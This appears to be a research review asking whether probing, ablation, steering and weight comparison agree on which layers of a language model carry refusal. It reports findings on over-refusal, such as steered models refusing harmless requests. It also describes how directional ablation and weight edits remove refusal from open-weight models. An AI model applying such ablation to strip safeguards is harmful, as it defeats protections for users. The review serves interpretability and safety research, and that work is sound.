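# Do different methods agree on which layers of a language model carry safety behaviour?

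## What it means to say that a layer carries refusal

Developers usually train a large language model to turn down certain requests, such as a request to write malware, before releasing it as a chat assistant. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. The model is a transformer, which is a stack of similar units called layers. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80. Since about 2024, several groups have tried to work out which layers are responsible for refusal, using quite different methods.

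Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite studies in which retraining eroded refusal even when the data was harmless. If a few layers carried refusal, a developer could freeze them and retrain only the rest. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed this for a contiguous band of layers in the middle of the model. Whether it can work depends on what it means for a layer to carry refusal.

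### Inside a layer

A layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Neither part overwrites what came before it. At each token position the model maintains a running vector called the residual stream, and each part computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, layer $\ell$ does this:

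$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector that stands for the token before any layer has acted on it. (The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling step.) Chaining them from the bottom of the stack gives a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

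The attention part moves information between positions. If the word that makes a request harmful is in the middle of a prompt, attention has to bring that information to the end, where the answer starts. The MLP part works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues describe its main functions as transforming features and retrieving facts.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced the picture of the residual stream as a shared channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So if layer 9 adds a signal meaning "this request is harmful", a researcher may find that signal at layers 10, 20 and 30, and finding it at layer 20 does not show that layer 20 contributed anything. Much of the confusion about where refusal is located comes from this persistence.

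### From base model to aligned model

Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model its general abilities. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that whether and when the model refuses depends largely on later training. That training can teach the model to imitate example answers (supervised instruction tuning) or optimise its answers to suit human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF). Constitutional AI replaces some of the human labels with the model's own critiques of its answers under written rules, and direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. All of these methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, but not its architecture.

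Safety training produces an aligned model. Its base model is the matching network without that training, which need not be a raw text predictor. In one of the pairs that Zong and colleagues study, the base model is a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its aligned partner had further safety training on roughly 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusal. The two networks have the same shape, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a researcher can subtract one from the other or swap them.

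### Five claims in one sentence

"Layer 12 carries refusal" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Saying that a layer carries refusal can mean that its activations contain readable information about whether a prompt is harmful. Researchers test this by recording the layer's activations on harmful and harmless prompts and checking whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell the two groups apart. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. It may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers.

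Saying that a layer carries refusal can mean that the layer is necessary, so that refusal disappears without it. Layer pruning tests this directly by removing whole layers. Directional ablation removes only the component of the activations along one chosen direction. Importance scores estimate how much the model's loss, output or internal activations would change without a given weight or neuron. A negative result from any of these methods is hard to interpret, since a second pathway may take over when the first is gone.

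Saying that a layer carries refusal can mean that the layer is sufficient for it. Under the strict definition that Barez and colleagues give, a component is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Activation patching comes close to testing this by copying an activation from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one and measuring how far the output moves towards refusal. Steering is a similar test that adds a refusal direction to the activations. The rest of the network still runs normally during steering, so a positive result shows only that the layer is sufficient in combination with the rest of the network.

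A fourth meaning is that safety training changed the layer's weights. Weight comparison measures the size of the change, which may or may not be related to refusal. Weight transplantation copies the aligned weights of chosen layers into the base model to see whether that makes it refuse.

Finally, saying that a layer carries refusal can mean that editing the layer changes the model's refusal behaviour. Rescaling and parameter editing test this by altering a layer's weights and observing what the model does. Defenders and attackers care most about this claim, but it is weak evidence about where refusal normally comes from. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention can work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use for the behaviour. They say this about steering, but it seems to apply to weight edits as well.

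### Counting refusals

All of these tests except the probe and the bare weight comparison need a way to tell whether the model refused, and there are three common ones.

The simplest way to detect refusal is keyword matching. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". They also show that this method can misclassify answers. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model politely explained that the Earth is round, an answer with none of the listed phrases and no harmful content. Another answer opened with a stock refusal and then supplied the harmful content. They therefore added a second score from a judge model, a separate language model that labels each answer safe or unsafe.

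Other studies use the judge to decide directly whether an answer is a refusal. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity prompts, uses a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral-7B to sort answers into refusals and non-refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) do the same with a classifier called WildGuard and check its labels by hand.

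In research on layers, the most worrying errors of a phrase list are those that vary with the model being tested. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that a Gemma base model refused 0.4% of harmless prompts according to string matching, but 3.2% according to the judge model LlamaGuard-3. For the fine-tuned versions, the judge usually gave the lower figure. The paper's explanation is that base models do not reliably use the stock phrases. A transplantation study tests hybrids of a base and an aligned model, so a phrase list could miss refusals in those hybrids. Zong and colleagues avoided the problem by reading every answer themselves.

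Using a judge model to identify refusals requires someone to decide what counts as one. The written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classify an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the actionable specifics as a refusal, and a reply that only asks for missing text as ambiguous. A phrase list would probably miss both. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges from different model families on the same answers and found good agreement on refusals of harmless prompts, but much less on which answers were harmful.

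The third approach skips the answer altogether. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model family tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens. They collect these in a set $\mathcal{R}$, add up the probabilities $p_t$ that the model gives them as the first token of its answer, and take the log-odds:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

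A score of 0 means even odds, 2.2 means a probability of about 0.9, and 4.6 means about 0.99. Computing the score takes a single pass through the network and gives a continuous number instead of a yes or no, which helps when testing every layer and position in turn. However, the score depends only on the first token of the answer. For Gemma the set contains only "I", so an answer that opens with "I would suggest" raises the score just as "I cannot" does.

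### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful prompts. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, typically those that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a program. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain many prompts of this kind.

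Al Hasan and Biswas found that the share of harmless prompts a model refused and the share of toxic prompts it answered unsafely were almost uncorrelated across 21 open-weight models (r = −0.032), so one can't be inferred from the other. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, both figures were below 1%.

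Suppose that strengthening a layer makes a model refuse harmful prompts more often. If the model also refuses harmless prompts more often, and to the same degree, the layer may control a general tendency to refuse and have little to do with recognising harm. Joad and colleagues saw something similar with steering, where all eleven refusal-related directions they tried raised both refusal rates together.

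Removing a layer can also make it look necessary for refusal when the model needs it to produce coherent language at all. If the model outputs gibberish without the layer, keyword matching finds no refusal phrases and counts the output as a failure to refuse. Li and colleagues ask for what they call locality, meaning that interfering with a supposed safety region should leave unrelated abilities intact. A removal experiment that does not check for this is hard to trust.

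### Which layer is layer 12?

Two papers whose layer numbers differ by one or two may be describing the same point in the model, because papers number layers differently and read the residual stream at different points. For Llama-3-8B, Arditi and colleagues report a refusal direction from layer 12 of 32. They count from 0 and read the residual stream at the start of a layer, so twelve layers (0 to 11) have added their output by that point. Barez and colleagues count from 1 and write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, so in their notation the same vector is $h_{12}$. "Layer 12" would mean $h_{13}$ to someone who counts from 0 and reads at the end of a layer, and $h_{11}$ to someone who counts from 1 and reads at the start.

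To compare models of different sizes, researchers divide the layer's index by the number of layers and call the result relative depth. Here that is 12/32, or 0.375. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, Arditi and colleagues report layer 25 of 80, again counting from 0. That index is about twice as large, but the relative depth is 0.31, which is slightly shallower. Using relative depth assumes that a larger model spreads roughly the same computation over more layers, which is not obviously true.

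### Should the methods agree?

If the methods picked the same layers, that would be a strong result, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But the structure of the residual stream gives some reason to expect differences even if every measurement is correct. If one group of layers wrote a refusal signal and a later group turned it into words, probes should succeed from the first group onwards, while patching the stream should have the most effect somewhere between the two groups. Weight comparison might point to either group or both. Barez and colleagues add that transformers often represent the same information redundantly, so a component with a strong causal effect may still be a small part of the mechanism.

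Some reported layer numbers identify only where researchers obtained a direction. Arditi and colleagues, for example, take a direction from layer 12 but ablate it at every layer of the network, so their experiment does not show that layer 12 in particular was necessary for refusal.

A more basic problem is that a single method may give different results when the prompts change. Li and colleagues ran existing methods for finding safety-related weights and neurons on ten different sets of prompts. The regions found with all ten sets mostly made up between 28% and 72% of the regions found with any of them. For the layer-level method that gave "safety layers" their name, they found support for the first step, which locates a rough band of layers, but could not reproduce the second, which is meant to determine the band's exact edges. Some of the disagreement between methods may therefore come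 from the choice of prompts.

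## Steering: where a refusal direction is found and where it acts

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate refusal directions at every layer of each model and kept one per model. A refusal direction is a direction in activation space; removing it weakens refusal, and adding it causes refusal. The layer number they report, such as layer 12 for Llama-3-8B, is the layer the chosen direction came from. The meaning of that number depends on how they chose the direction and where in the network they then used it.

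### Computing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer. They looked only at the tokens that follow the instruction, which are formatting tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so a difference between the activations there must come from what attention has carried over from the instruction. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they subtract one average from the other:

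$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mu_i^{(l)}$ is the mean activation over the harmful prompts and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ is the mean over the harmless ones. Researchers call the result a difference-in-means vector. Its length is the distance between the two means, and $\hat r$ is the same vector rescaled to length 1. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five formatting tokens after the instruction, so there are 160 candidate vectors, one for each pair of layer and token.

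This calculation contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, without reference to whether the model refuses them. Because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Later work extracts a separate harmfulness direction, and *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar at around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, close to the layer that gave the best refusal direction in the earlier Llama-3-8B.

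### Removing it and adding it

Directional ablation deletes whatever part of an activation $x$ lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

The number $\hat r^{\top} x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat r$. In two dimensions, if $\hat r$ points along the first axis and $x$ is (3, 4), removing the component of $x$ along $\hat r$ leaves (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues remove this component at every token position and at two points in every layer, before attention and before the MLP, so that the model can never represent the direction. They show that this is equivalent to changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it cannot write along $\hat r$. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also ablates one direction at every layer and position, including in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that splits its MLPs into many parallel "experts".

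Activation addition is more local. It adds the vector at full length, at all token positions but only at the layer it came from:

$$x^{(l)\prime} = x^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

In Llama-3-8B, ablating the refusal direction reduced the share of responses to harmful prompts that contained a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a judge model labelled safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

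Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Ablating it at every layer cannot show which layer matters, but a less quoted experiment in the same paper helps narrow this down. They subtracted $r^{(l)}$ at its source layer alone, which moves the average harmful activation exactly onto the average harmless one, since $\mu - r = \nu$. In Llama-3-8B, refusals again fell to 1% and safe answers to 16%, almost the same as with ablation at every layer. So the twenty layers from layer 12 upwards depend on information already in the stream and do not rebuild refusal once the stream has been changed at layer 12. It remains unclear which of the twelve earlier layers wrote that information.

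The single-layer version also does more damage than ablation. On the model's own answers to harmless prompts, it raised cross-entropy loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it to 0.213. Subtracting a fixed vector pushes harmless activations well outside their normal range, because they had little of the component to begin with. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called affine concept editing that is meant to avoid this. It acts only at the extraction layer and sets the component to its average value on harmless prompts.

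### How one layer gets chosen

To pick one vector from the candidates, Arditi and colleagues score each of them on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, using the log-odds that the answer opens with a typical refusal token. The necessity test ablates the candidate throughout the network and averages the score over harmful prompts (the bypass score). The sufficiency test adds the candidate at its own layer and averages the score over harmless prompts (the induce score). To limit side effects, they also compare the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts with and without ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The chosen layer and position are then

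$$(i^*, l^*) = \arg\min\ \text{bypass} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{induce} > 0,\ \ \text{KL} < 0.1,\ \ l < 0.8L$$

where $L$ is the number of layers.

The last condition excludes roughly the final fifth of the network. Close to the output, a difference between harmful and harmless prompts may simply be the direction that produces the word "I" or "As", and removing it would stop the model from producing its usual opening without affecting anything more abstract. The exclusion is sensible, but it limits the search in a 32-layer model to layers 0 to 25, so the finding that refusal directions come from the middle of the network is partly a result of that limit.

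Only the sufficiency test is limited to the layer each candidate vector came from. The necessity test removes each candidate from all layers, so it ranks the vectors rather than the layers they came from. Two vectors pointing in the same direction would get the same bypass score even if they came from different layers.

The table lists the choices for all thirteen models. Layers count from 0, and position −1 is the last token before the answer.

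| Chat model | Chosen layer / total | Relative depth | Token position | Induce score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 / 24 | 0.63 | −1 | 1.641 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 / 32 | 0.53 | −1 | 1.107 | 0.069 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 / 40 | 0.58 | −1 | 1.606 | 0.014 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 / 80 | 0.78 | −1 | 1.885 | 0.034 |
| Yi 6B | 20 / 32 | 0.63 | −5 | 1.968 | 0.046 |
| Yi 34B | 37 / 60 | 0.62 | −1 | 1.865 | 0.069 |
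| Gemma 2B | 10 / 18 | 0.56 | −2 | 6.709 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 / 28 | 0.50 | −1 | 6.851 | 0.091 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 / 32 | 0.44 | −1 | 5.941 | 0.073 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 / 40 | 0.65 | −1 | 2.794 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 / 80 | 0.26 | −1 | 5.191 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 / 32 | 0.38 | −5 | 7.681 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 / 80 | 0.31 | −5 | 0.126 | 0.021 |

Nine of the thirteen relative depths fall between 0.44 and 0.65, but the full range is 0.26 to 0.78. Model size does not explain the variation, since within Llama-2 the relative depth rises from 0.44 to 0.65 and then falls to 0.26 as the models get larger.

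Several of the selected directions only just satisfy the selection rules. In Qwen 72B the highest permitted layer is 63 and the selected layer is 62, so a later layer might well have been selected without the cut-off. The vector for Llama-3 70B has an induce score of 0.126, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%. With 32 validation prompts, a slightly different sample could have disqualified this vector and changed the reported layer.

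Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran the same selection on Qwen-2.5-7B, and only one combination of layer and token position passed. The others either failed to induce refusal reliably or changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much. The layer reported for such a model is the only one that passed, but other layers may still have a usable direction. The researchers also train directions by gradient descent, with an explicit penalty for side effects, and argue that this lets them choose the layer freely. In their main comparison, however, they train at the layer that difference-in-means had already picked, so that comparison doesn't test how freely the layer can be chosen.

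Siu and colleagues select the layer without examining the text the model generates. They add a candidate direction while the model processes harmless prompts and measure how similar the resulting activations are to those that harmful prompts normally produce. Then they ablate the direction on harmful prompts and compare the activations with those that harmless prompts normally produce. They choose the candidate with the highest total similarity. They compare activations only in the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, which they think are probably downstream of where refusal forms. Steering with the directions they select works about as well as with the earlier method. They also exclude late layers and candidates with a high KL divergence, so their method does not independently test whether the late layers matter.

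Safety training need not have altered the chosen layer. Arditi and colleagues took the directions from four chat models and looked for them in the matching base models, which do not refuse. The base models' activations already lined up with these directions on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Safety training seems to have connected an existing representation to refusal, and the layers that make this connection could differ from those that build the representation.

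### Giving every layer its own direction

If the chosen layer is only where the direction is cleanest, directions from other layers should also work when each is used in its own layer. A small 2026 replication tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experimenter used 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts to compute a difference-in-means vector at each of the 32 layers, at the token that ends the user's turn. They then ablated each vector only at its own layer and found the largest effect at layer 12, the same layer that Arditi and colleagues report for the previous version of the model.

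They then compared three ways of ablating refusal directions on 100 harmful test prompts. The model stopped refusing 97% of the prompts when they removed layer 12's direction from every layer. It also stopped refusing 97% when they removed each layer's own direction from that layer, and 98% when they did the same but skipped layer 12.

The experimenter concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across the layers and that no single layer is necessary. The results are consistent with both this explanation and a simpler one.

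What a layer writes stays in the residual stream, so even if ablation skips layer 12, the ablation at layer 13 removes layer 12's contribution, because the two layers' directions are probably similar. A test of whether layer 12 is necessary would have to leave the neighbouring layers unablated too.

Although the percentages were nearly identical, the average refusal score after ablation was −3.67 with layer 12's direction and about −1 in the other two conditions. If the replication computes the score as log-odds, as Arditi and colleagues do, these values correspond to refusal probabilities of roughly 2.5% and 27%. Layer 12's direction suppressed the usual opening of a refusal more strongly than the layers' own directions did. The count of refusals could not show this difference because all three conditions were so close to 100%.

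Refusals were counted by keyword, which produced false positives. Reading the answers showed that some of the few remaining "refusals" were compliant answers containing a listed word such as "cannot". Before any intervention, the same list flagged 15 of 100 answers to harmless prompts as refusals, and none of them was a real refusal. A difference of one percentage point between conditions is therefore not meaningful.

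The replication also covers only one model, and models given the same safety training can fail on different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) put 75 small base models through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. These failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between two models from separate runs on the same data. The figures describe behaviour and not layers, but they make it risky to assume that a mechanism found in one checkpoint will be the same in another.

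*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) provides more direct evidence of redundancy. It uses an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into recurring patterns, or features. Switching off some features in early layers caused other features, inactive in the normal run, to become active in later layers and contribute to refusal. The paper also finds that the activations of harmful prompts align increasingly with the refusal direction up to the layer where the direction was measured. Several layers each adding a little would produce that pattern, although some of the rise may occur because the direction fits its own layer best.

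### Where prompts separate and where steering works

A less compute-intensive way to choose a layer is to find where harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to tell apart. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) compared this method with steering in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They needed to know which layer to analyse for their main aim, which was to trace refusal back to individual training examples.

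They projected the activations at each layer onto that layer's difference-in-means direction and computed Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. They then ran an ablation test and an addition test on the layers with the highest values, using 16 held-out prompts for each test. The table shows their proportions as counts.

| Layer | Cohen's $d$ | Harmful prompts still refused after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition | KL |
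|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.31 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0.1148 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.0787 |
| 7 | 2.49 | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 0.1425 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.0504 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.0525 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0.0377 |
| 11 | 2.27 | 3 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.0440 |

Layer 7 separates the prompts best, but the model still refused more than half of the harmful ones after ablation there. At layer 10, the separation is slightly weaker, but both interventions work almost perfectly. Habibi and colleagues treat layer 10 as the place where the direction affects refusal and the signal at layer 7 as a correlate.

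The contrast between 9 of 16 and 0 of 16 is too large to be sampling noise, but the finer ranking is unreliable. Layers 9 and 10 differ by a single prompt, and Cohen's $d$ varies by less than a tenth across the whole table, so the layer that separates best is only slightly better than the others. Ablation works well at layer 8, but addition has no effect there, although it does at the layers on either side. The paper also describes layer 10 as having the lowest KL divergence of the candidates, though the figure for layer 5 is lower.

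The interventions complicate the comparison. Habibi and colleagues subtract 2.1 times the component along the direction, which reverses that component instead of removing it. When they add the direction, they use a vector of the same length at every layer, but activations usually grow longer as layers add to them, so the vector may have a strong effect at one layer and a weak effect at another. They also used separation to decide which layers to test, so the results don't cover layers beyond 11.

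Early separation can come from superficial differences between prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones with high accuracy from layer 1 onwards. The paper warns that the probe may have picked up on differences in vocabulary and source dataset between the two groups of prompts. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes a stricter measure of how much easier the prompts become to separate after a particular attention or MLP component adds its output. This at least discounts information already in the residual stream.

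*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used directions computed from text to steer models that accept images, one layer at a time. The steering amplified the component each activation already had along that layer's own direction. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 19 in InternVL-3.5-8B and layer 31 in Gemma3-4B. Gemma3-4B has 34 layers, so the 80% cut-off would have excluded its peak.

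However, steering with a strong effect was not always useful. At layer 10 of Gemma3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. D'Incà and colleagues found that image activations tend to point along the refusal direction whether or not the image is harmful, so steering amplified something that had little to do with safety. They eventually chose layers based on separability, whether a second set of prompts yields the same direction, and whether safe prompts stay clearly on the safe side.

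### If there is more than one direction

All of this assumes that each layer has one refusal direction to find. Wollschläger and colleagues dispute that. They searched for sets of mutually perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \ :\ \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

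They call such a region a concept cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The effect weakened as the number of dimensions grew, and sooner in smaller models.

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ unchanged. But the next layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole activation, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Two mechanisms that look independent at layer 12, for example, may therefore interact by layer 20. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, under which ablating either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer considered, and they still found several directions that approximately met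 it.

Removing more of these independent directions at once weakened refusal further in Gemma-2-2B, and removing four or more weakened it more than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this effect. This fits the Llama-3.1 replication, where using 32 directions instead of one made little difference. The difference-in-means directions from different layers are probably versions of the same signal, so the layers where such a direction works do not each represent a separate mechanism.

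A layer chosen with harmful prompts might not be the right one for other kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven types of refusal. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to the directions for requests that were beyond the model's abilities or missing details. Ablation also left some components of refusal in place.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates a component tied to harmful content from one tied to self-referential prompts in Gemma-2-9B, and ablates each at layers 9, 20 and 31. At layer 9, ablating the harmful-content component barely changed compliance with harmful prompts (+0.05 on the paper's scale), while ablating the self-referential component had a moderate effect on self-referential prompts (+0.35). The harmful-content component began to matter at layer 20 and still mattered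 at layer 31.

By layer 31, removing the direction also affected self-referential prompts and changed how the model worded its answers. Impersonal warnings that a request was dangerous replaced first-person refusals. The paper suggests that late layers encode the language of refusal more than the category of the request. A keyword list would count many of those warnings as a loss of refusal, which makes it easy to overestimate how much a late layer contributes to the decision to refuse.

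## Recognising harm and producing a refusal

The refusal directions that steering studies use may partly represent harm. If a model recognises harm in one group of layers and produces the refusal in another, two methods can identify different layers and both be right. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this split by reading activations at two tokens of the same prompt.

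### Two tokens in one prompt

Zhao and colleagues compare the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt, a formatting token just before the answer begins. They chose this pair because chat models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens that follow the request. Refusal therefore seems to depend on something that happens at those tokens.

Typical prompts can't show what it is. The model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both respects. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. At each layer they found the centre of each typical group and asked which centre a mistake $h$ lay closer to. One version of the measure is a difference of cosine similarities:

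$$s(h) = \cos(h,\, c_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\, c_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful group, and activations for harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last token of the prompt, activations instead grouped by whether the model answered or refused. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, averaging over the middle layers. The last token of the request was the only one where activations for these mistakes grouped by harmfulness in every model they tested, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 families.

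Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own interpretation. The activations at the last token of the prompt might still reflect the model's judgement of harm, and the model might have made the mistakes because that judgement was wrong. Grouping alone can't rule this out.

A signal's location includes its token position as well as its layer, and the position constrains the layer. Attention at layer $\ell$ writes to the last token using the earlier tokens as they stood after layer $\ell-1$, so a harm signal at the end of the request can influence the last token only in a later layer than the one that wrote it. Arditi and colleagues took their Llama-3-8B direction from the formatting token right after the request, but most of their other directions from the last token of the prompt. Their layer numbers therefore don't all describe the same point in the computation.

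### Pulling the two directions apart

Zhao and colleagues compute one difference-in-means vector at the end of the request, which they call the harmfulness direction, and another at the end of the prompt, which they call the refusal direction. In Llama 2 the two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering cannot distinguish them.

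One test distinguishes recognising harm from refusing by linking them to opposite answers. The prompt describes a request and asks whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to bake a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a harmful request, the model answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

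This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that steering towards refusal leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. "No" is a refusal-like word, and a direction that simply made such words more likely would produce these results even if the model's judgement had changed. A reader raised a related point under the online write-up of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers. They added that without the two prescribed answers, the steered model might ignore the question and decline, or still say something like "No".

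Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of the replies of Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. In a repeat of the Llama test that matched the length of the added vectors and included a random direction as a control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". So the causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is fairly good in Qwen but doubtful in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that several of the layer studies rely on.

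### Why a low cosine proves little

The figure of 0.1 looks like a direct measurement of separateness. It depends on which prompts, tokens and layers the researchers use.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows how the choice of prompts can affect the cosine. An early version of its analysis also found a cosine of about 0.1 in deep layers and concluded that refusal and harm were separate features. The paper then varied harm and alarming wording independently. The model refused every harmful request, even those worded plainly. It also refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming wording, compared with 8% of those worded plainly. These over-refusals had produced much of the low cosine, so the paper dropped its claim. The same problem could affect the grouping test of Zhao and colleagues, which uses harmless requests that the model refused.

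In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction taken at the end of the request and a refusal direction taken at a later position. When both directions were taken at the end of the request and each dimension was rescaled to the same spread, the cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson discounts the high value because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. At the formatting token where the template ends and the answer begins, even unrelated directions can have a sizeable cosine, because activations there vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models studied. At ordinary content tokens, the number is more than 33 in the three models with a reported figure.

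*HARC* finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the similarity peaks near layer 12 and is lowest at layers 20 to 28. Removing a refusal direction at layer 12 may therefore also remove some of the harm signal, and an ablation experiment wouldn't show which signal mattered.

Qwen-2.5-7B has no such peak, and the cosine between its directions stays at 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network. Yet *HARC* compares five model families and describes the directions as more entangled in Qwen and Mistral and more cleanly separated in Llama and Gemma, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's low cosines. The comparison also uses layers that the method selected partly because the directions were dissimilar there, so it isn't independent evidence that they are dissimilar in general. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls the directions "partially distinct". Over several turns of conversation,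 directions from the end of the request kept separating prompts better than directions from the formatting tokens.

### How the harm signal grows with depth

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, follow harm through the whole stack at a single token, the last one in the prompt. At each layer $\ell$, counting from 1, they use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts:

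$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\,(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}), \qquad p_\ell = \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)$$

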